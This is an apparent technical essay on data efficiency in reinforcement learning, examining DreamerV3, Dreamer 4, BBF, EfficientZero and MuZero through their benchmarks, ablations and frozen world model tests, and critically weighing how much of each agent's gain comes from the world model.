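An algorithm tuned for one game often fails on the next because the numbers are of a different size. A Minecraft episode yields at most about 12 points, while good Atari scores can run to hundreds of thousands. Hafner and colleagues handle this with a function they call *symlog*:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

DreamerV3's symlog function turns 1 into 0.69, 100 into 4.62 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, and treats negative numbers symmetrically. Numbers near zero hardly change. The network learns to predict the compressed number, and the inverse function restores the original scale.

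Rewards and returns need a further step because they vary by chance. If a state leads to 0 points half the time and 1,000 the other half, 500 is the right average but describes neither outcome. The network therefore assigns probabilities to a row of fixed values, spaced closely near zero and widely further out, and uses the weighted average as its prediction. The size of each training adjustment then depends only on the probabilities, so a huge score can't destabilise the network.

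*Return normalization* does a similar job for the actor, which gets a bonus with a fixed weight for acting randomly. The bonus would have almost no effect next to returns in the thousands, so DreamerV3 divides returns by S, the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It does this only when S is above 1. When rewards are rare, most returns are noise around zero, and dividing by a smaller S would amplify the noise until it outweighed the bonus and the agent stopped exploring.

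Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Every technique helped on average. The treatment of the dynamics and representation losses helped most, followed by return normalization and the method of predicting rewards and values. Each technique was typically essential for some tasks and made no difference to others. Several were not new. Free bits came from the first Dreamer, and MuZero already predicted values as probabilities over a fixed set of numbers. Much of DreamerV3's generality therefore comes from combining known fixes, which mildly supports 1a3orn's view that modest changes to existing agents still bring large gains.

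The "one configuration" was not identical in every test. Hafner and colleagues tuned the settings on Atari and on robot control from camera images, then applied them to other domains, including Minecraft. They kept most settings fixed but varied the replay ratio to suit each test's budget, from 32 in Minecraft to 1,024 in a set of small diagnostic tasks. In the 2024 version, they also used a smaller network for robot control.

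### Results across domains

The 2024 version has the fullest score tables:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget per task | DreamerV3 | Strongest rival in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | 830% (median) | MuZero, 693% |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million steps | 66.0 | PPG, 64.9 |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | 500,000 steps | 871 | DMPO, 801 |
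| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | 861 | DrQ-v2, 770 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tasks | 23 | varies | 66% | Bootstrapped DQN, 60% |

Hafner and colleagues also ran PPO, the standard general-purpose model-free algorithm, with one fixed configuration, and DreamerV3 beat it in every domain. DreamerV3's leads over specialised agents are smaller and less secure. On ProcGen, it scored higher than PPG in nine games and lower in seven. For control from joint readings, the Nature version uses 20 tasks, doubles the budget and adds TD-MPC2 to the comparison, and DreamerV3 only matches the best agents. With Wang and colleagues' much smaller budgets, it fell well behind both TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2.

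DreamerV3's Atari lead over MuZero also depends on which MuZero result is used. In 2021, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported a median of 1,010% on the same number of frames by training more heavily on old positions. The emulator settings may differ, since Hafner and colleagues used a mode in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action.

DreamerV3 has a clear weakness in exploration. It scored 0.01 out of 1 in BSuite's exploration category, compared with 0.68 for Bootstrapped DQN, an agent designed for exploration.

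The most striking claim about sample efficiency comes from DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D rooms and mazes. Scores are percentages of human performance, with anything above 100% counted as 100%:

| Agent | Frames | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 100 million | 31.0% |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 71.4% |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 66.3% |
| IMPALA | 10 billion | 85.1% |
| R2D2+ | 10 billion | 85.4% |

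DreamerV3 used a tenth of the data to beat the score IMPALA reached at 1 billion frames, which Hafner and colleagues describe as "a data-efficiency gain of over 1,000%". The size of the gain depends on the score chosen for the comparison. DreamerV3 did not reach IMPALA's final score within its training budget, and in one large maze it scored 117 while the fully trained IMPALA scored 316.

The claimed gain in data efficiency also depends on the choice of tasks. In the 2023 version, Hafner and colleagues used eight DMLab tasks, on which DreamerV3 scored 54.2% after 50 million frames and IMPALA scored 51.3% after 10 billion. They claimed a gain of "over 13000%". On all 30 tasks, the claimed gain was less than a tenth as large.

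Hafner and colleagues point out that IMPALA was not designed for data efficiency, and in 2023 they added that tuning might make it more data-efficient. Kielak's Atari results support this possibility, since Rainbow matched SimPLe when it was given more updates per step. No one has tuned IMPALA this way for this comparison, so the tenfold figure probably overstates how much of the gain comes from DreamerV3's algorithm.

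### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft is a harder test of generality. Each episode starts in a new, randomly generated 3D world, and the agent has to obtain 12 items that build on one another. It starts by collecting a log, which it turns into planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With that pickaxe it mines cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, and the stone pickaxe lets it mine iron ore. The furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, the tool it needs to mine the last item, a diamond. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second.

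The agent earns 1 point the first time it obtains each item in an episode, and gains or loses 0.01 for each heart of health. Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse, which they are compared with Breakout's, but the agent probably needs the eleven that come before the diamond. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, a reward one minute away is discounted to less than 3% of its original value, and a reward 20 minutes away to almost nothing. The intermediate rewards give the agent a nearby goal at each stage and indicate the right order, but it still has to learn how to obtain each item and how many of each it needs.

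Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control and to read:

- The agent chooses from 25 actions, some of which craft an item in a single step. Human players arrange the ingredients in a menu with the mouse.
- It sees a small 64 × 64 image but also receives exact counts of everything it carries, along with its health, hunger and breath.
- Blocks break much faster than normal. The 2023 version gives the speed-up as a factor of 100.

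The last change addresses the difficulty of breaking blocks, which in the normal game can require holding down a button for hundreds of consecutive steps. An untrained agent chooses among its 25 actions at random at each step, so the probability of choosing the right one 400 times in a row is (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁵⁹. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting. That is reasonable, but DreamerV3 still solved an easier game than the one people play.

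Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on Minecraft with its default settings, and Hafner later described the test as an afterthought. All ten DreamerV3 training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps. The model-free agents IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO found none, even though the team had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for the task. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points per episode, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

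Finding a diamond once is much easier than finding one reliably. At the end of its 100 million steps, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250. The 2023 figures were lower:

| | 2023 version | 2024 and 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 10 |
| Runs that found a diamond | 24 | 10 |
| Diamond episodes | 50 over all of training | 0.4% at the end of training |
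| Replay ratio | 16 | 32 |

The 40 runs of 2023 totaled 4 billion steps. An episode lasts at most 36,000 steps, so there were at least 111,000 episodes, and fewer than 0.05% of them produced a diamond. The later rate covers only the end of training, when the agent is at its best, so the two rates are not directly comparable. However, the number of runs that found a diamond rose from 24 of 40 to 10 of 10, which is unlikely to be luck. If each run still had a 60% chance, the probability of all ten succeeding would be about 1 in 165. Before the later runs, Hafner and colleagues had doubled the replay ratio and changed the network, the optimizer and the replay buffer.

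### How long DreamerV3 played

The game runs at 20 steps a second, so the full budget comes to

100,000,000 / 20 = 5,000,000 seconds ≈ 1,389 hours ≈ 58 days

of non-stop play. The Nature version puts it at "about 100 days of in-game time", which does not follow from its own figure of 20 steps a second. The later paper on Dreamer 4 lists 1,400 hours for DreamerV3, in agreement with the calculation. In the 2023 experiments, the earliest diamond came after 29.3 million steps, or 17 days of play, and the median run took 74 million, or about 43 days.

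An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to find a diamond. The agent trained for more than 4,000 times as long, but that ratio compares the agent's learning time with the playing time of a person who had already learned the game and brought a good deal of knowledge to it. Comparing performance after training makes more sense. The agent's success rate of one in 250 episodes, each up to half an hour long, means up to 125 hours of play per diamond, on a version of the game with faster mining and simpler crafting.

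Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* gives a much shorter figure, attributing to Hafner the statement that Dreamer needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. That matches the training time in the paper, which was 8.9 days on one graphics processor for all 100 million steps. The agent collected experience from 64 copies of the game at once. Together they produced about 130 steps a second, six and a half times the speed of normal play, so 58 days of experience fitted into nine. Nine days of play at normal speed would be 15.6 million steps, about half of what the fastest run of 2023 needed to find its first diamond.

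The same article quotes Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who helped build VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI. VPT learned from videos of human play and used 720 graphics processors, while DreamerV3 used one. Clune called DreamerV3 "a major step forward for the field" and said an even bigger target would be killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 got its diamonds without playing the game at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT: 2,541 hours of paid contractors playing Minecraft, with every mouse movement and key press. They set aside a tenth for testing. Training has three phases:

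1. A *tokenizer* learns to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers. Then a large transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same transformer learns to predict what the human player did next, given a label for one of 20 tasks such as "mine iron ore". This is *behaviour cloning*, or learning to act by imitation. It also learns to predict when the task succeeds, which provides the reward.
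3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on sequences that the world model generates. The world model itself stays fixed.

The model produces each frame by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Diffusion models often need 64 stages or more per frame, and the plain version of this one generated 0.8 frames a second. Hafner and colleagues trained it to skip most of the stages, so that four are enough, and streamlined the transformer. The final model generates 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

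Small errors add up in long imagined sequences, which is why SimPLe limited its sequences to 50 steps. Dreamer 4 reduces this problem by predicting the clean frame directly, which leaves less fine-grained error to build up, and by adding a little noise to the past frames it works from, so that small flaws in its own output matter less. To test the model, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier model of the game. However, Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

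In the third phase the agent asks only whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than the critic expected, and ignores by how much, so that all 20 tasks count equally. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the loss is

−α · avg⁺(ln π) + (1 − α) · avg⁻(ln π) + β · KL[ π ‖ π(cloned) ]

where avg⁺ averages over the actions that did better and avg⁻ over those that did worse. The last term holds the policy π close to the imitation policy from the second phase. This probably also keeps it in situations that resemble the recordings, where the model's predictions are most reliable.

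Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. They compared it with four agents that learned only by imitation:

| Item (% of episodes) | Dreamer 4 | Imitation from the world model | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
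| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
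| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An imitation policy that started from the Minecraft world model did better than one that started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The network evidently learned things that help with playing the game by learning to predict its video. Training in imagination made almost no difference to the easy items and the most difference to the hard ones. It raised the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Dreamer 4's diamond rate of 0.7% amounts to seven episodes, compared with none for the same agent before imagination training. If the agent were equally good before and after that training, all seven successes would come after it only once in 128 times.

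Part of the agent's success comes from a written plan. During the test, Hafner and colleagues steer it through a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining 10 logs and crafting 20 planks to mining diamonds. The agent learned how to carry out each stage, but people set the order. Without task instructions, the imitation policy built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with them.

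The list also complicates the comparison with VPT, which had no such list. Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with a hundredth of the data, since VPT's policy trained on 270,000 hours of web video with action labels predicted by a model. But their imitation agent without instructions, trained from scratch on contractor recordings alone, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, and VPT never made one. So some of the data saving comes from accurate action labels and a better imitation method, not from the world model.

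### Few action labels

Most online video has no record of the player's or camera operator's actions, so Hafner and colleagues also tested how many action labels the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only some of those hours, then measured how closely its predictions matched real footage. On their scale, a model trained with no action labels scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%. With 10 hours of labels, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%.

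In a second experiment, the world model was given actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and tested in the game's two other dimensions, which have different blocks and colours. It reached 76% and 80% there, despite having seen those dimensions only in unlabelled video. This is encouraging for training on web video, but it concerns only the world model. The agent that found diamonds learned its policy from fully labelled recordings.

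### Two kinds of data efficiency

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | Its own play | Recorded human play |
| Hours of experience | about 1,400 | 2,541 |
| Steps in the real game during training | 100 million | 0 |
| Input | 64 × 64 image and item counts | 360 × 640 image |
| Controls | 25 actions, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Block breaking | Sped up | Normal |
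| Episode limit | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The two diamond rates can't rank the agents, because the agents played under different rules. They also learned from different kinds of experience. DreamerV3 started with random actions and had to discover that wood leads to planks and planks to a pickaxe, so its 1,400 hours measure how fast an algorithm learns from trial and error. Dreamer 4 learned from people who already knew how to play, and half of its training sequences in the later phases showed them completing one of the 20 tasks. It needed no trial and error in the real game, but it used more hours of experience than DreamerV3 and got a strong prior from skilled play.

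Dreamer 4's efficiency is valuable where a half-trained agent could break something, as with a physical robot, and where recordings already exist. *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which learn from large amounts of human data and then improve through reinforcement learning on sequences they generate. It adds that the larger world model is slower to sample from. DreamerV3 is the more direct test of algorithmic headroom because its training data did not include anyone else's solution to the task.

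*NashDreamer* (September 2026) extends the older, recurrent design to two-player zero-sum games in which each player has hidden information. A single compressed state is not enough in these games because it may include information that one player cannot know. NashDreamer therefore imagines what each player would observe at every step and keeps a separate record of what each one knows. This requires the decoder during imagination, whereas standard Dreamer uses it only as a training signal.

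## How much of the saving comes from the world model

EfficientZero and DreamerV3 both have a world model and learn from far less play than earlier agents did. But their developers also changed how much the agents learn from each stored step, how large the networks are and what the networks have to predict. To find out what the world model adds, researchers compare these agents with model-free ones that share the other changes, or interfere with the model and measure how the score changes.

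### Replay as a substitute for a model

The first challenge came three months after SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues had found that SimPLe scored higher than Rainbow in 20 of the 26 games. They had tuned Rainbow for small budgets, but only on Pong and with runs of 1 million steps, ten times the test budget. With the settings they chose, Rainbow collected 20,000 steps, a fifth of the Atari 100k budget, before it started learning.

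*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect more from Rainbow. It defines planning as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. Replay fits that definition, and a replay buffer works like a model. For any situation and action in the buffer, it supplies the exact reward and next situation. If an agent learned a perfect model of everything it had seen, and used it only to regenerate steps from those situations, its updates would be the same as those from replay. A real learned model makes mistakes, so used this way it should do no better than replay, and it takes more computation.

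They also show that mixing a buffer with a model can make learning unstable. In a game with two situations and no rewards, the true value of both situations is 0. Suppose the agent estimates the first as w and the second as 2w, where w is a number it learns, and the game moves from either situation to the first or the second with equal chance. The average next estimate is then 1.5w, or 1.485w after a discount of 0.99. If w starts above zero, updating the first situation raises it, because 1.485w is more than w, and updating the second lowers it, because 1.485w is less than 2w. When more than about two thirds of the updates start from the first situation, w grows without limit. Evenly replaying whole recorded episodes can't cause this, since each situation is updated as often as the recorded play reached it. With a learned model, the starting situations come from the buffer and the next ones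 from the model, so the two sets may contain the situations in different proportions.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to help more in two other uses. One is looking ahead from the current situation to choose a move, as MuZero does. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it, fails, and collects the data that corrects the mistake. The other is planning backwards from a situation to the ones that could have led to it, because errors then mostly affect imagined situations that the agent never meets. Both sped up learning in their small maze experiments. They expected least from SimPLe's method, which trains on steps imagined forwards from real frames.

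The equivalence has limits. A model can predict the result of an action that the agent never tried, and a buffer can't. SimPLe's imagined sequences also run for 50 steps, so they move well away from recorded play. The argument makes a tie plausible, and van Hasselt and colleagues tested it by changing Rainbow's settings:

- The agent updates its network after every step instead of every fourth.
- It starts learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
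- Its value targets add up 20 real rewards instead of 3 before ending on an estimate.

"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" tested a version of Rainbow, later known as DER, with a smaller network and more frequent updates. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 16 of the 26 games in the paper's table, although the text gives 17. It trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million imagined ones. The frequent updates mattered most. Going back to one update every four steps cut the score sharply, and making each update four times as large did not make up for it.

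Kielak explained SimPLe's result in the same way in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*. Simulated steps contain no more information about the game than the real steps behind them, but they let the agent update many more times per real step. Kielak estimated that SimPLe's simulated steps amount to about 31 updates per real step for a DQN-style learner, compared with Rainbow's usual one update every four steps. When Kielak raised Rainbow to 8 updates per step, its median score was 20.4% of the human level, compared with SimPLe's 10.2%. In Freeway, the game where Kaiser and colleagues had reported the largest benefit from their model, this version of Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe scored 16.7.

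Kielak's conclusion that the gains came from the extra updates and not from the new methods is a little too strong. The two agents won 13 games each, but SimPLe had the higher mean in Kielak's normalized scores, 37% to 29%, because of large wins in Boxing and Crazy Climber. The results do show that the model was unnecessary for SimPLe's level of performance. That level was far below human play, though, so the comparison left open whether a model is needed to get much further.

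### BBF reaches human level without planning

In 2021 the saving seemed to come largely from the world model, since no model-free agent came close to EfficientZero. Then *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) presented BBF, a model-free agent that matched it. BBF's network estimates a value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

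BBF descends from the tuned Rainbow of 2019, and Schwarzer and colleagues list scores for the steps in between. The last column is the interquartile mean, where 1 is the human reference:

| Agent | Main addition | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| DER | Rainbow with settings for little data | 0.183 |
| DrQ(ε) | Training on altered copies of the screens | 0.280 |
| SPR | Predicting its own future internal states | 0.337 |
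| SR-SPR | Periodic resets, with up to 16 updates per step | 0.631 |
| BBF | A larger network and changes that make it work | 1.045 |

The agents differ in several settings at once, so the gaps between rows only roughly measure how much each addition contributes. Still, the score rose more than fivefold without any planning.

An agent that updates its network many times per step tends to overfit to its first, poor experience and then learn slowly from later play. To counter this, SR-SPR periodically resets the last layers of the network to random values and moves the earlier layers 20% of the way to random values. The agent then relearns from the stored steps. BBF moves the earlier layers 50% of the way and resets every 40,000 updates, which is about every 5,000 steps of play at 8 updates per step.

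BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the standard width, whereas earlier agents usually had three convolutional layers. Schwarzer and colleagues also changed how the network is trained. Right after a reset, each value target sums 10 real rewards, and that number falls to 3 over the next 10,000 updates. The agent therefore learns quickly at first and then settles on more accurate values. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 on the same schedule, so distant rewards gradually count for more. Weight decay limits overfitting by keeping the network's weights small.

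In their ablations, Schwarzer and colleagues found that widening the network alone hurt SR-SPR, whose score peaked at one to two times the standard width and then collapsed. BBF's score kept rising up to four times the width and was about the same at eight. The 15-layer network beat the older design at every width with about a third fewer parameters. BBF led SR-SPR by about 0.45 at every replay ratio they tried, so more updates and a better network each helped separately. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still treats the loss of sample efficiency in larger networks as a problem to solve, and suggests averaging several networks as a possible remedy.

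Schwarzer and colleagues also removed BBF's self-predictive loss, and the score fell substantially. The loss comes from SPR and is closely related to EfficientZero's consistency loss, so BBF learns something like a world model but uses it only as a training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy ranks the loss sixth among BBF's changes, behind the larger network, the extra updates, the resets, the shrinking targets and weight decay.

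### BBF beside EfficientZero, and a newer model-free agent

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, report a model-free agent that is slightly ahead of BBF on two of the three averages:

| Agent | How it uses a model | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
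| DIAMOND | Imagination | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 | 11 |
| EfficientZero | Search | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | Training signal only | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | Not at all | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | 14 |

Schwarzer and colleagues' figures for EfficientZero differ slightly from those of Ye and colleagues, mainly because they list a higher score in Qbert.

BBF and EfficientZero perform about equally well overall. Each leads on some averages, and the 0.025 gap in interquartile mean is too small to be meaningful when EfficientZero has only three runs per game, against 50 for BBF. They do well on different games, with BBF scoring higher in 16, including Kangaroo (6,615 to 724) and Frostbite (2,385 to 296), and EfficientZero in 10, including Asterix (25,558 to 3,946) and Qbert (14,449 to 4,447).

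EfficientZero and BBF replay similar amounts of data, so replay doesn't explain their tie. EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step, but each uses eight times as much data as one of BBF's. Both agents also train on nearly the same predictive loss. EfficientZero has search, which BBF lacks, while BBF has a larger network and resets. The tie doesn't show that search is worthless, because BBF's advantages may have offset its benefit, and nobody has retrained EfficientZero without search. EfficientZero V2, which also searches, has higher mean and median scores than BBF, which suggests that search still adds something to good model-free methods.

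Chen and colleagues' agent is further from a world model than BBF is. As they describe it, the agent is trained only on errors in value, with no loss for predicting future states. They trace instability in such agents to a feedback loop. When an action earns a reward, the network raises its value in that situation and also in the next, similar one. The target for the first situation then uses the inflated value of the same action in the second, which raises it again. If replay repeats the same step many times, the estimate can approach r/(1 − γ), or 100 points for a 1-point reward at a discount of 0.99. Their agent breaks the loop by excluding the action that was just rewarded when it computes the next value. It also averages several networks and resets a layer when a few of its weights become much larger than the rest.

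Their table shows that an agent can reach the human reference on Atari 100k without learning to predict the game, although the table leaves out both versions of EfficientZero and the agent's lead over BBF is small. The agents that rely on imagination have clearly lower interquartile means, with STORM and DIAMOND at about 0.64 and DreamerV3 at 0.490.

Schwarzer and colleagues also checked whether BBF's changes were tuned to the 26 games in Atari 100k. Every change also helped on 29 other Atari games, usually more than on the original set. They also ran BBF in a harder setting where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. After 100,000 steps, it roughly matched a DQN trained on 500 times as much data, on both the original and the new games. Every agent scored lower on the 29 new games, so absolute scores on Atari 100k overstate how well these agents play Atari in general,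 but BBF's lead over older algorithms doesn't come from the choice of games.

### What search contributes to MuZero

The most direct test of planning comes from Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses its search to set training targets, to choose moves while it collects experience, and to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on one at a time and ran each version ten times on eight tasks. Two were Atari games, and the others included 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robot control. A score of 0% is a random policy and 100% is the full MuZero:

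| Where the agent uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looks one step ahead to set its targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it produces targets that teach the policy better moves and also chooses the agent's moves, which gives it better games to learn from. Search during the final test added little on most tasks and was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

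The search also doesn't need to be deep. An agent that looked only two steps ahead learned reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban, and in most of the other tasks depth made little difference. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well. Too many simulations hurt performance in several tasks, probably because errors in the learned model add up. Hamrick and colleagues point out that an agent can do the equivalent of a one-step search with model-free methods, so some tasks may not need a model for strong final performance.

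They then replaced the learned model with the real game simulator, so the trained agent could search without model errors. Scores typically improved by about 2 percentage points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at the largest search size, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would turn dangerous again, which a player can't see. Search also depended heavily on the policy and value networks. When the search tried every action equally instead of following the policy, performance collapsed even with a perfect model, because the value estimates were poor for moves the agent rarely makes. In a simplified Ms. Pacman with new mazes, search with the true simulator helped a little, but the agent still scored far below one trained on those mazes.

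These experiments gave MuZero plenty of data, and Hamrick and colleagues left its data-efficient variant, Reanalyze, for later work. At 100,000 steps, search could matter more because a good training target helps more, or it could matter less because the model is worse. The 46.7% baseline still uses the learned model for one step, so the gap to 100% measures the value of deeper search. It leaves out whatever the model contributes by shaping the network's internal states.

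### What Dreamer learns from

Dreamer's developers tested that last contribution. In a Dreamer agent, errors in predicting images and errors in predicting rewards both adjust the internal states on which the policy acts. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on DreamerV2, one experiment blocks one of the two signals at a time over 55 Atari games. The model still learns to predict both images and rewards, but only one kind of error can change its internal states:

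| Blocked signal | Games with a lower score | Games with a higher score | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Rewards | 22 | 15 | 18 |

Blocking the image signal hurt performance in almost all cases, while blocking the reward signal made little difference overall. One reason may be that states learned from images also keep details not yet linked to reward, which help when the agent reaches new situations.

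Hafner and colleagues repeated the experiment with DreamerV3, blocking either the image reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which is unsupervised because it uses only what the agent sees. Most earlier reinforcement learning agents relied on rewards and values instead. This result fits EfficientZero's ablations, in which the consistency loss mattered more than the other two changes.

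Neither Dreamer experiment isolates the effect of imagination, because the policy trained inside the world model in every version. The results show which signals build useful internal states. A model-free agent could use the same signals, and BBF does something close to this with its self-predictive loss.

### Policies trained inside a frozen world model

If agents like DreamerV3 succeed because their models simulate the game well, a new policy should be able to learn the game inside the finished model. Lu and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They trained five agents in the usual way, froze each final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own training procedure and no further interaction with the real game. They then tested each new policy in the real game.

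In the table, each pair gives the original agent's score and then the new policy's. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The means and medians are human-normalized and follow from Lu and colleagues' scores for each game:

| Agent | Pong | Mean, 26 games | Median, 26 games | Games where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 → −20.9 | 0.81 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.03 | 23 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 → −13.3 | 1.41 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.03 | 22 |
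| Simulus | 20.8 → −11.6 | 1.73 → 1.29 | 0.75 → 0.26 | 22 |
| STORM | 18.7 → −21.0 | 1.03 → −0.14 | 0.36 → −0.01 | 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 → −9.6 | – | – | – |

They tested DIAMOND only on Pong because it was too slow to run on all the games.

The new policies did worse than the originals in 93 of 104 comparisons, and in a typical game three of the four agents lost nearly all of their advantage over random play. DreamerV3's remaining mean of 0.27 comes mostly from Krull, the one game where its new policy did better. STORM's new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns 10,780 points. To score that far below random play, a policy has to learn something wrong, such as repeating one useless action. Only Simulus held up well. Its new policies kept about three quarters of the original mean score and still played Breakout, Boxing and Road Runner far better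 than the human reference.

Lu and colleagues also had an outside Pong player, trained on the real game, play inside each frozen model. Balls and paddles vanished, the ball reversed direction in mid-air, and one model stopped responding correctly to the player's actions. The agents' own policies produced normal-looking games in the same models, because each policy had developed together with its model.

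These world models are poor simulators of the whole game, even when the agent that uses them plays very well. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model works as a "local data augmentor". It generates plausible variations on recent play, close to what the current policy does, and new data from the real game keeps correcting it. This is close to van Hasselt and colleagues' account of replay, except that the model can also vary the recorded steps. If a policy learns to exploit a mistake in the model, it loses points when it returns to the real game, and the agent collects the data needed to fix the mistake. A new policy trained inside a frozen model never gets that correction.

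A second experiment supports the explanation only in part, since constantly correcting the model evidently matters for some agents and not for others. Lu and colleagues stopped updating the model during or at the end of normal training, then let the agent keep playing and learning for 1.5 times the usual number of steps in total. In Pong, DreamerV3's score fell from 1.0 to −19 or lower, and DIAMOND's fell from 20.8 to between 11 and 16. TWISTER lost less when the freeze came early, and Simulus did better with the freeze than without it. STORM's results varied with no clear pattern.

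Lu and colleagues trained each agent once and tested it over 20 episodes, and some of their reproductions were much weaker than the published agents. Their reproduction of TWISTER scored 0 in Freeway, for example, while its developers report 32. Such problems affect individual games, but they can't easily explain a drop in nine comparisons out of ten.

The gap between the original agents and the new policies can support opposite conclusions about headroom. If weak models are enough for strong scores, the models can't contribute much to those scores. But weak models also leave room for improvement. Lu and colleagues tried to improve the models in Pong by adding a loss for errors in drawing the ball. With the same policy-training method throughout, this raised DIAMOND's score from −9.6 to −1.0 and Simulus's from −16.8 to −5.1. They tested it only on frozen models trained from a fixed set of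 recordings, so it is still unknown whether a more accurate model would also make the full agent learn faster.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues report a much more favourable result with a different kind of world model. They gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of each environment and had it write a program to play, using feedback from test runs. On tasks such as StarCraft battles and grid puzzles, the programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with far less interaction, and some worked without any trial and error. The source code is an exact model of the environment, so the agent didn't have to learn one from play, and it also started with a great deal of prior knowledge. The experiment shows how useful a correct model can be, but not how much experience a learned model saves.

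### Which changes produced the saving

The second premise of the headroom argument is that agents reached human data efficiency on some tasks because of better algorithms, not because of more hardware or a convenient benchmark. The evidence supports ruling out a convenient benchmark for BBF, which kept its lead over older agents on 29 unfamiliar games. It also supports the claim that better algorithms were responsible, although several different changes contributed, and using the world model as a simulator accounts for a small part of the gain.

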